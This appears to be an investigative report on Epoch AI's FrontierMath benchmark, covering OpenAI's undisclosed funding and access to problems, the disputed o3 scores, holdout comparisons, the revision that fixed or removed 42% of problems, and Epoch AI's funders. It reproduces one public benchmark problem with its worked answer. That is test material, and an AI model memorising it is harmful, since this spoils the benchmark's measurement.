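FrontierMath, Epoch AI's best-known work, is a collection of several hundred difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI paid for it, owns the 300 problems at its core and can see most of the solutions. Epoch AI launched the benchmark in November 2024 without disclosing any of this, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know either. Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its support that December and explained the terms in January 2025, after a contractor complained publicly.

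### Problems that a program can mark

By late 2024, leading models scored over 90% on popular mathematics benchmarks, so those tests could no longer show much progress. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced a much harder benchmark. More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems, each of which typically takes a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. Fields Medalist Terence Tao looked at some of the research-level problems and called them "extremely challenging".

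Each FrontierMath problem has to be new and unpublished, so that a model can't have memorised the answer from its training data. A program must be able to check the answer, which is usually a whole number or another exact object such as a matrix. Someone who hasn't done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing it. Other mathematicians review every problem. In a second review of a random sample, they found errors in about one problem in 20. That rate looks very low now that Epoch AI has had to correct or remove 42% of the problems.

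Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* allows a model up to a million tokens on each problem to reason and run Python code before it submits an answer. The model gets one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, so marking takes little work and leaves no room for leniency. But mathematicians mostly write proofs, and a program that checks only the final answer doesn't verify the reasoning behind it.

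The problems come in four tiers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three range from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Tiers 1–3 now have 295 problems and Tier 4 has 43. Twelve of these are public.

The easiest of the five examples in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* is to count the solutions of x³y + y³z + z³x = 0 in a number system with 5¹⁸ (about 3.8 trillion) elements. Solutions that are multiples of one another count as one, and x = y = z = 0 is excluded. Trying every combination would take far too long, so the published solution starts with smaller systems of 5, 25 and 125 elements, where a computer quickly finds 6, 26 and 126 solutions.

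It is tempting to conclude that the answer is always one more than the size of the system. But a theorem about such equations shows that the count also depends on six fixed numbers, which the three small cases are enough to determine. Their effects cancel out in the small systems but not in the large one:

5¹⁸ + 6 × 5⁹ + 1 = 3,814,708,984,376

The simple pattern gives an answer that is off by nearly 12 million, so a lucky guess is very unlikely here. Epoch AI corrected the solution it first posted after three readers found mistakes in it. Outsiders can't check the solutions to the private problems in this way.

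### From a pilot to an o3 announcement

Nat Friedman, a technology investor and former head of the software company GitHub, paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full project and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI lists the project among its collaborations but does not disclose how much OpenAI paid.

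Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. Epoch asked before the November 2024 launch but did not get permission in time, so the paper came out without OpenAI's name.

On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, and reported that it had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI added a sentence to the paper the same day thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The sentence didn't make clear that the support included money, or mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions. Someone reading about o3's score that day could not have known that OpenAI had tested its own model on problems whose answers it held.

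In January 2025, a contractor who had worked on the benchmark wrote about the arrangement on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who study AI risk. According to the contractor, Epoch AI had not told the mathematicians about OpenAI's involvement even after the o3 announcement. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most of them thought that only Epoch AI would use their work. The contractor had also heard secondhand that OpenAI had the problems and solutions.

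Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder and associate director of Epoch AI, confirmed most of this in a reply under the post. Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch AI published a fuller clarification a few days later.

### Who owns and sees the problems

| Matter | Terms for the 300 commissioned problems |
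|---|---|
| Ownership | OpenAI owns all of them |
| Problem statements | OpenAI can see all of them |
| Solutions | OpenAI can see all except those to a 50-problem holdout set |
| Testing | Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results |
| Sharing | Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to give the problems or solutions to anyone else |
| Training | OpenAI agreed verbally not to train models on them |

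Under these terms, Epoch AI could publish a bad result for an OpenAI model, or a better one for a competitor, without asking OpenAI first. But OpenAI could study the problems in advance, unlike Google or Anthropic, and Epoch AI could not fix that imbalance by itself.

According to Epoch AI, its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, gave it $70,000 in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath. Because of OpenAI's ownership, this charitable grant may have partly paid to improve a company's property.

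Epoch AI's early statements about the holdout set were confusing. Besiroglu's reply described it as a set OpenAI had not seen, which implied that it already existed. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, then wrote on Reddit that the team was still building it. Glazer promised to test o3 with OpenAI having "zero prior exposure to the holdout problems" and said the test would be "airtight", as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model*.

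Within days, Epoch AI clarified that OpenAI would receive the holdout problems without their solutions. This was compatible with Glazer's promise only if Epoch AI tested o3 before handing over the problems. In any later test, OpenAI would already have the questions.

### Three accounts of what Epoch AI could disclose

Besiroglu initially put much of the responsibility on the contract, which "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source" and OpenAI's access to the data. In the same reply, Besiroglu wrote that Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians, though not systematically, that an AI lab was paying, but not which one.

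According to the clarification, Epoch AI could not publicly name OpenAI without permission, but the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI acknowledged that many contributors had not known this.

In June 2025, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, gave a third version, writing that Epoch AI had made the mistake of disclosing "the OpenAI funding relationship" only to contributors who explicitly asked.

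The first two accounts are consistent if the contract restricted disclosure of OpenAI's name and access but not of the existence of a company sponsor. The third, Sevilla's, is harder to reconcile with them because, taken literally, it means that people who asked learned about OpenAI, whereas Besiroglu had written that Epoch AI did not name the lab. Sevilla may have meant only that those who asked learned that some AI company was paying. Otherwise, either Besiroglu's account was incomplete or Epoch AI named the company to some people later, once it had permission. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the contract and the messages to contributors.

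On any of these readings, Epoch AI could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying, but either chose not to or didn't think of it. The contract explains why it did not name OpenAI, but not why so many mathematicians thought they were working on an ordinary nonprofit project. Telling only the people who ask is a poor way to inform contributors, because those with no reason to suspect a company sponsor are the least likely to ask.

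Some contributors suspected that the project had an industry sponsor. One mathematician later described guessing from the start that there was one, probably OpenAI, and drafting an email to withdraw. The mathematician never sent it and was glad to have stayed. Others might have withdrawn, especially if they saw the benchmark as a warning system for dangerous AI and did not want to help a company build more capable models. They could no longer make that choice once they had handed over their problems.

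### Did access help o3?

The harshest public criticism, quoted by Meyer (2025) in *'Manipulative and disgraceful'*, came from Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of claims that human-level AI is close. Marcus said OpenAI had designed its presentation of o3 to make the company look closer to that goal than it was. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained on the problems "directly or indirectly", for example by using them to generate similar ones. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about training when the magazine published Meyer's article on 21 January.

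Even under a ban on training, a developer could gain an advantage by testing many versions of a model on FrontierMath and keeping whatever raised the score. The final model would be better suited to this benchmark than to mathematics in general. A user called bruce, who collected the statements on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether Epoch AI expected OpenAI to respect the agreement in this broader sense, and whether Epoch AI had tried to get more than a verbal promise.

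A few days later, Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said that OpenAI had not trained on FrontierMath, on anything derived from it or on any data aimed at it, and had not used it to guide the development of o1 or o3. McAleese added that the company downloaded the problems for its tests long after it had finalized the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the version it would announce.

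The dates make McAleese's account plausible. Epoch AI launched the benchmark with a version dated 22 October 2024, and OpenAI announced o3 less than two months later, which left little time to build a model around the problems. But OpenAI may have received some of them earlier, and nobody outside the company could check the account. It also covered only o1 and o3, and OpenAI has had the problems throughout the development of every model since then.

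A written promise would have been easier to enforce if a whistleblower had come forward. But one of the contributing mathematicians pointed out that Epoch AI would have had no way to check whether OpenAI was keeping it. A company can also train on a problem by accident if a copy ends up in a large collection of training text.

Glazer believed that o3's score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it, but would not vouch for it until Epoch AI had tested the model itself. Paul Romer, a Nobel-winning economist, disagreed about the incentive in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. He argued that reputation keeps scientists honest because a single lie can end a career, while a technology company may only need people to believe a lie until it has beaten its competitors.

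Romer also argued that the holdout set was not really held out. OpenAI had the problem statements, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them, perhaps even the people who had written them. This would be cheap, because if each problem took a specialist three days, all 50 would take 150 working days, less than a year's work for one person.

Romer is right that withholding solutions can't stop a company determined to cheat, but it does protect against less deliberate problems, such as a file of answers getting into the training data. To defeat the holdout set, OpenAI would have had to hire people to help it cheat and rely on all of them to keep quiet. There is no evidence that it did, but a benchmark is more useful if nobody has to judge how honest a company is.

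Epoch AI partly met this objection when OpenAI commissioned Tier 4, the hardest set. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI withholds the statements and solutions of 20 of the 48 private problems. OpenAI therefore can't hire someone to solve those 20. Epoch AI did not extend this protection to the older tiers. In 2026, its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them.

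Some people thought the critics went too far. Rute (2025), writing on a forum for users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, agreed that Epoch AI had made "a huge mistake" but pointed out that most earlier benchmarks had been public, so any company could have trained on them. Researchers relied on developers to remove the problems from their training data. By that standard, FrontierMath was better protected than most benchmarks, despite OpenAI's access.

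The comparison is fair with regard to leaks. But every developer has the same access to a public benchmark, and everyone who reads a score knows that the developer could have seen the answers. Epoch AI had presented FrontierMath as unpublished, so readers had less reason to distrust o3's score than they would have had with a public test. By June 2025, Sevilla had accepted that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its models' results.

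### Promises for the next benchmark

In its January clarification, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they agreed to take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. In June, Sevilla also said that for future benchmarks, Epoch AI would keep ownership, give AI companies equitable access and name the funders at release. Equitable access could mean publishing the problems or letting any company use them for a fee.

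These promises did not change the terms of FrontierMath itself. OpenAI had commissioned the harder problems before the clarification, and in June it was still the only AI company with access to FrontierMath, including the forthcoming Tier 4.

In January 2026, Epoch AI introduced a separate benchmark of mathematics problems that nobody had solved. It named Schmidt Sciences, a charitable funder, as the source of the grant in its *FrontierMath* announcement. Professional mathematicians propose the problems, and Epoch AI writes a program for each one, called a verifier, that can recognise a correct solution even though none is known yet. It sells access to the verifiers and has promised to offer it uniformly, with no exclusive deals. A buyer whose model solves a problem must tell both Epoch AI and the mathematician who proposed it, and all three then have the right to publish the result.

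Epoch AI is the sole owner of this benchmark, as Sevilla promised. OpenAI was the only buyer of verifier access listed on the project's page after its September 2026 update. Other companies can buy the same access, which is a clear improvement on the original contract. But OpenAI again has a tool that its competitors don't, and Epoch AI again receives money from a company whose models it tests, though this time it discloses this on the benchmark's page.

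Epoch AI had less to sell to a sponsor in its next benchmark. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI published both the problems and the code, so any developer can run the test on its own models. A model has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, which a computer can check, so there are no secret answers for a sponsor to see.

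Epoch AI did not name a sponsor in the announcement. It spent about $20,000 on computing for the main test and more than $220,000 across all its attempts, most of it on extra runs with a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It may have paid for this from its general funds, in which case it had no sponsor to disclose. But it did not say whether OpenAI provided the computing free or at a discount. After the dispute over o3, a sentence on who paid would have been worth including.

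## What later checks showed about FrontierMath scores

Epoch AI's later tests found no sign that OpenAI's access to FrontierMath raised its models' scores, but the tests could easily have missed a moderate advantage. Mistakes in the problems were more serious. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems, and all the models' scores rose. By September the best model had solved nearly all of Tier 4, and Epoch AI had turned to problems that no mathematician has solved.

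### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published its own test of the released model, which scored around 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matches Epoch AI's. How OpenAI got the higher figure remains unclear.

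OpenAI probably let o3 use much more computing per question than Epoch AI did. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said at the launch that o3 scored above 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted in *Nobody’s Perfect OpenAI o3 o4 Reasoning Models Have Some Kinks*. Such settings let a model reason for longer, or try a problem several times and choose among its answers. Epoch AI gave each model a fixed budget, which was 100,000 tokens until November 2025 and is now a million. OpenAI may also have used a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work.

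The released o3 was also a different model from the one tested before release. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a rival benchmark and had tested the earlier model, said the public version used less compute.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests another possible cause: OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. This difference wouldn't explain the whole gap if the larger set contained nearly all of the smaller one. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers, so a model that failed every added problem would still have scored about 16% on the larger set, rather than 10%.

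OpenAI's smaller model, o3-mini, shows the same pattern. In a comment under the LessWrong post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI noted that OpenAI had announced two scores for each model, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Epoch AI's own test of o3-mini gave 11%. Because the gap appears in both models, it more likely comes from the test settings than from something peculiar to o3.

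Epoch AI's low result is also evidence that the released o3 had not memorised the solutions wholesale. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems, so a model that had memorised them would have scored far more than 10%. The result does not rule out memorisation by the December version, which outsiders could not test on FrontierMath.

### Problems OpenAI could see and problems it couldn't

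If access helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on the problems that OpenAI has than on those Epoch AI holds out. Epoch AI has published this comparison for three models:

| Model | Tier | Solved with full OpenAI access | Solved in the holdout set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 4 | 3 of 28 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 | 10 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 | 11 of 20 |
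| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 123 of 237 | 22 of 53 |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports "no evidence of over-fitting" in the GPT-5.2 Pro result. All three models did better in Tier 4 on the held-out problems, which OpenAI had never seen. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did ten percentage points worse on the held-out problems, which would be consistent with an unfair advantage on the others. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.4 Pro's difference was not statistically significant in either Tier 4 or Tiers 1–3.

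With so few problems, only a very large advantage would stand out. The margin of error on the difference between two groups is roughly:

95% margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here *p* is the share of problems the model solves overall, and *n₁* and *n₂* are the sizes of the two groups. If the model solves half the problems, the margin is 15 percentage points for Tiers 1–3 and 29 for Tier 4. A true ten-point advantage on the shared problems in Tiers 1–3 would therefore usually be too small to distinguish from chance, but it would add about eight points to the overall score.

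On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro scored higher on the held-out problems than on the ones shared with OpenAI, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce. On a standard test, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the held-out problems happen to be easier. In that case, OpenAI's access could have raised the scores on the shared problems without showing up in the comparison.

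Epoch AI could largely resolve this by also splitting the scores of Google's and Anthropic's models between the held-out problems and those shared with OpenAI. Neither Google nor Anthropic has the problems, so their models' scores would show how much easier the held-out set is. If Google's model also scored 30 points higher on that set, GPT-5.4 Pro's pattern would be ordinary. If Google's model scored the same on both sets, OpenAI's access would still not explain why its own model did worse on the shared problems. Epoch AI's posts on GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro don't include this comparison.

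GPT-5.4 Pro solved 11 of the 20 held-out research-level problems, whose statements and solutions OpenAI did not have. Twenty problems are too few for a precise score, but the result shows that the model could do well without the answers.

### Errors in two problems out of five

Epoch AI had found isolated mistakes before 2026. In January it fixed two Tier 4 problems, one of which had a faulty marking program that had denied credit to five OpenAI models. On 11 May Epoch AI announced that a review with the help of AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems, and that it believed most of the flags were right. After mathematicians had checked them, it released version 2 on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives these numbers:

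| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

A third of 350 is about 117, so the full review affected roughly 30 more problems than the first announcement implied. The pre-launch check of a random sample had implied only 17 or 18 in total.

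These errors mostly made models look worse than they were, because a model that gave the right answer got no credit if the official one was wrong. GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from 35% (17 of 48 private problems) to 73% (30 of 41) with version 2. Even if GPT-5.5 had solved all 12 corrected problems and kept all its earlier successes, it would have reached only 29, so at least one of the extra solutions must have had another cause, such as ordinary variation between runs.

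Bogaart and colleagues reported that models ranked in a similar order on both versions, so officials who used FrontierMath to compare companies were not badly misled. But the errors made AI look less capable than it was, which badly misled officials who used the scores to judge how close AI was to expert mathematicians. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* examined repeated attempts by many models, including 32 runs of GPT-5 that together solved only one problem that no other run had. Extra attempts seemed to have stopped helping because the remaining problems were too hard, but many of those problems probably had wrong answers.

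The faulty problems could also provide a better test for cheating than the holdout sets. A model that had memorised OpenAI's copy of the solutions would have repeated the mistakes in it, and two models are unlikely to reach the same wrong 13-digit number by accident. Epoch AI could use its records of old runs to count how often OpenAI's models gave the official answer when it was wrong, compared with Google's and Anthropic's. With up to 135 corrected problems, the comparison could detect a much smaller advantage than one based on the 20 or 53 holdout problems.

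The original scores already rule out the crudest form of cheating. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems in Tiers 1–3 whose solutions OpenAI had. If it had known all the official answers, including the incorrect ones, it would have scored close to 100%.

Epoch AI lists a 2026 "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its projects for OpenAI, without a description or a price. Given the name and the year, it was almost certainly all or part of the review behind version 2. OpenAI owns the 300 commissioned problems, so it had a reason to pay for repairs. But that would mean the benchmark's sponsor helped pay for a revision that changed the scores of its own models and its competitors'.

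In its May and June notices, Epoch AI did not name the AI model that flagged the errors. This matters because a model is most likely to flag a problem when its own answer differs from the official one. If it makes the same mistake as the problem's author, nobody notices, and the model keeps getting credit for a wrong answer. A review by an OpenAI model could therefore slightly favour OpenAI even if the human checkers were careful. The first results show no such bias, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led both parts of version 2.

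### A forecast overtaken by the answer key

FrontierMath scores have risen very quickly, but the change of version makes the rise look steeper than it was:

| Date | Model | Version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | 1 | About 10% | – |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | – | 31% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 87% | 88% |
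| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | – | 98% |

The last score, 97.6%, comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI has access to only some of those, so Epoch AI probably ran the test. Between 13 and 20 of the problems held out from OpenAI remained after the revision, depending on which ones Epoch AI removed, and the model must have solved all of them or all but one. As long as the audit didn't give OpenAI access to those problems, this is the strongest evidence that an OpenAI model's high score is genuine.

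The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved the last remaining Tier 4 problem in another attempt, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The International AI Safety Report quotes an expert forecast that AI would score 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Claude Fable 5 nominally passed both levels in June 2026, but the forecasters were predicting scores on the original problems, and about 43% of those in Tiers 1–3 had errors. A model that solved every sound problem and got no credit for the rest would have scored 57%. On that basis, meeting the 2027 forecast would have required solving about 96% of the sound problems, and the 2030 forecast may have been impossible to reach.

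On that reading, the experts' forecast for the first date was too slow by months rather than years, and the second date is meaningless. The adjustment is rough, because models may still have received credit for correct solutions to some flawed problems. But a government that compared 75% directly with 87% would conclude that AI had reached the 2030 level four years early, even though much of the difference comes from corrected answers.

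### Problems without an answer key

A model can reach a correct answer without doing the mathematics the problem's author had in mind. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem after apparently finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. The mathematician Jay Pantone judged the models' solutions to two problems valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts Pantone hadn't intended.

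Epoch AI's two newer benchmarks have no answer key because they use unsolved problems. Open Problems, which began with the grant from Schmidt Sciences, grew to 50 problems in July 2026. Mathematicians had seriously tried and failed to solve all of them. AI had solved three by then. Bogaart and colleagues explain that AI's most impressive contributions to mathematics had so far come from applying known techniques, and that some of these problems might require new ones.

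The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the 68 problems for FrontierMath Erdős that seemed the most interesting and difficult of the 652 still unsolved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives every model the same budget of $300 per problem, so a company can't get a higher score just by spending more. Epoch AI also limits each attempt to 72 hours of working time. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

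When Epoch AI tried again with larger budgets and different setups, GPT-6 Astra solved three more problems, but each solution cost more than $300. It solved one of them in two of four attempts, for $405 and $1,384. Similar differences in budget and setup probably explain why OpenAI's two scores for o3 differed, but on the Erdős problems readers can see what each solution cost.

The requirement to write proofs in Lean also makes the benchmark harder than the mathematics alone. When an OpenAI model solved a different Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from first principles a known result that the paper could cite. A model might therefore find a proof and still score zero because it ran out of money before finishing the code.

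A benchmark of open problems also becomes less useful as people solve them. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had solutions, many from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Future models' training data may include these solutions. Epoch AI can drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. That would leave 51 problems for a model trained on data up to the end of October, and fewer for later models.

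In October Epoch AI also began publishing reviews of other organisations' benchmarks. Its experience with FrontierMath is a good argument for doing so, because the errors remained after expert review and more than a year of use.

### How much FrontierMath counts in the capabilities index

Most officials who want a single measure of AI progress will probably look at the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than at one mathematics test. The index estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The slope describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out the method, which relates the three like this:

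expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one with 160 should score 73%, and one with 130 should score 12%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. This makes it possible to compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models connect those tests. Epoch AI likens the result to chess ratings, which can be used to compare players who have never played each other.

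Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. The two anchor models were released about 14 months apart, so at that pace GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead equals about six weeks of progress.

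FrontierMath has no fixed weight in the index. It is one of 59 benchmarks, or slightly more than one if its parts count separately, so a mistake in it would barely move the score of a model with many other results. It has more influence on the score of a new model with few results, or of a model that solves about half of its problems, because a benchmark reveals little about a model that solves almost none or almost all of them. Under the index's formula, a small gain in capability raises a 98% score less than a tenth as much as it raises a 50% score. GPT-6 Astra's Tier 4 result therefore shows that the model is very capable but gives little information about how capable it is.

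Epoch AI also corrects the index for known mistakes. It rescales results from the original FrontierMath using an error rate of 43%, so that the highest score a model could fairly get counts as 100%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on Tiers 1–3 would become about 88%. Nobody knew before the audit that the original scores needed this adjustment, so earlier editions of the index would have treated FrontierMath as harder than it was.

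FrontierMath matters more in the separate mathematics index, where GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170. It scored 164 in the software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. GPT-6 Astra's narrow overall lead therefore depends on how much of the evidence comes from mathematics, and OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, the best-known test in that subject.

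## Who funds Epoch AI and what protects its independence

About 96% of the money on Epoch AI's list of donations came from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, which has strong views on the dangers of AI. Epoch AI also sells research to AI companies whose models it tests, and it owns shares in companies in the industry it measures. The known errors in its figures don't consistently favour its funders or clients, and outsiders can recalculate many of the figures. It is much harder to tell how funders and clients affect what Epoch AI chooses to study.

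### One large donor and several small ones

Epoch AI lists donations of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, which used the name Open Philanthropy until 2025, has made nine grants:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | General support |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
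| March 2025 | $70,000 | FrontierMath improvements |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data centre tracker |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| Total | $47,845,707 | |

The other donors gave far less:

| Donor | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | May and October 2026 | $195,000 and $451,000 | General support |
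| Jaan Tallinn | January 2025 | $600,000 | General support |
| Likith Govindaiah | January 2025 | $400,000 | General support |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | January 2025 | $200,000 | Pilot for a new benchmark |
| Sentinel Bio | September 2024 and 2025 | $80,000 and $85,000 | Tracking biological AI models |
| Girish Sastry | December 2025 | $100,000 | Robotics research |
| Carl Shulman | March 2023 | $100,000 | General support |
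| Schmidt Sciences | December 2025 | Not disclosed | Pilot of unsolved maths problems |

The disclosed amounts total $50,056,707, of which Coefficient Giving gave 95.6%. Without the October 2026 grant, its share would still be 92%. The other donors' $2.2 million would have covered only about five months of Epoch AI's 2025 spending of $5 million.

The October grant alone would cover four and a half years of spending at the 2025 level. But spending rose 70% in 2025, and if it kept rising at that rate, the grant would last only about 16 months from the start of 2027. In January 2026 Epoch AI was trying to raise $3 million and thought it could use another $10 million. Coefficient Giving's grant was larger than the combined $13 million.

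### What the clients pay

Apart from governments, Epoch AI's listed clients fall into three groups:

| Type | Client | Work |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | OpenAI | FrontierMath (2024–25), its data audit and a verifier for unsolved problems (2026) |
| | Google DeepMind | Joint report (2024–25), model evaluations (2025), test of an AI system for mathematicians (2026) |
| | xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
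| | Anthropic | Small pilot for a benchmark (2024) |
| | Blitzy | Software engineering evaluations (2025) |
| Investors | Bridgewater Associates AIA Labs | Consultations (2025–26) |
| | Sequoia Capital Global Equities | Research on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error (2025) |
| Research bodies | AI Index | Report on the cost of AI development and a study of AI applications (2024–25) |
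| | Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) | Report on power demand for AI training (2024–25) |
| | METR, which tests AI models | Software engineering benchmark (2025) |

Epoch AI doesn't publish what its clients paid, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. It raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025. The donations it lists for that year come to almost $10 million, which leaves about $350,000 for the Schmidt Sciences grant, smaller gifts and all client payments. That seems too little for 13 commissioned projects and consultations, especially since Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. Some of the payments were probably counted in other years.

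The same subtraction for 2024 leaves far more. Epoch AI raised about $7.4 million that year, and its listed donations come to $4.2 million. The remaining $3 million or so probably includes OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath, but it may also include small gifts and instalments of earlier grants. Clients could therefore have supplied at most two-fifths of Epoch AI's income in the year it launched FrontierMath.

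Epoch AI's 2024 tax return, copied in Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, shows $100,000 of income from services. A single unnamed client must have paid all of it, because the form deducts $5,000 for each large client and the result is $95,000. The return covers only $180,010 of revenue because Epoch AI still had a fiscal sponsor that year.

Epoch AI's donors and clients also overlap. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological risks, appears among the donors, and in 2025 Sevilla described it as one of the clients for whom Epoch AI wrote brief private reports while publishing the underlying data.

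### A funder with views on AI risk

Coefficient Giving began funding work on AI safety about a decade ago. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that recent progress in AI made those early bets "look quite prescient". Estimates of rapid growth support that judgement, so Epoch AI might hesitate to publish evidence of a slowdown. The funding also matters far more to Epoch AI than to Coefficient Giving, which was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. That year's grants to Epoch AI were about 1.3% of Coefficient Giving's total but five times what Epoch AI had spent in 2025.

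Coefficient Giving also uses Epoch AI's estimates to forecast when advanced AI will arrive. Those forecasts guide its AI grants, so it has good reason to want accurate numbers. But estimates that make advanced AI seem close strengthen the case for spending more on AI, including on Epoch AI, which could create a feedback loop.

The best evidence that Coefficient Giving doesn't directly pressure Epoch AI is that their leaders disagree openly. In 2025 Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, publicly described becoming more sceptical of AI risk from learning more about AI, and supported faster development on balance. Coefficient Giving made its largest grant to Epoch AI the following year. It evidently doesn't require the director to share its worries, but it could still prefer some findings to others.

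The source of Coefficient Giving's money may become a bigger problem. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* explains that the grantmaker was set up to give away the fortune Dustin Moskovitz made as a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of the $7 billion it has given so far. Smith calls the grantmaker a favourite of Anthropic executives, but Berger insisted that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

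Berger estimated that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public, but did not know how much would go through Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies increasingly depends on their valuations. If Anthropic's staff became major donors to Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI would be measuring Anthropic with money made from Anthropic shares.

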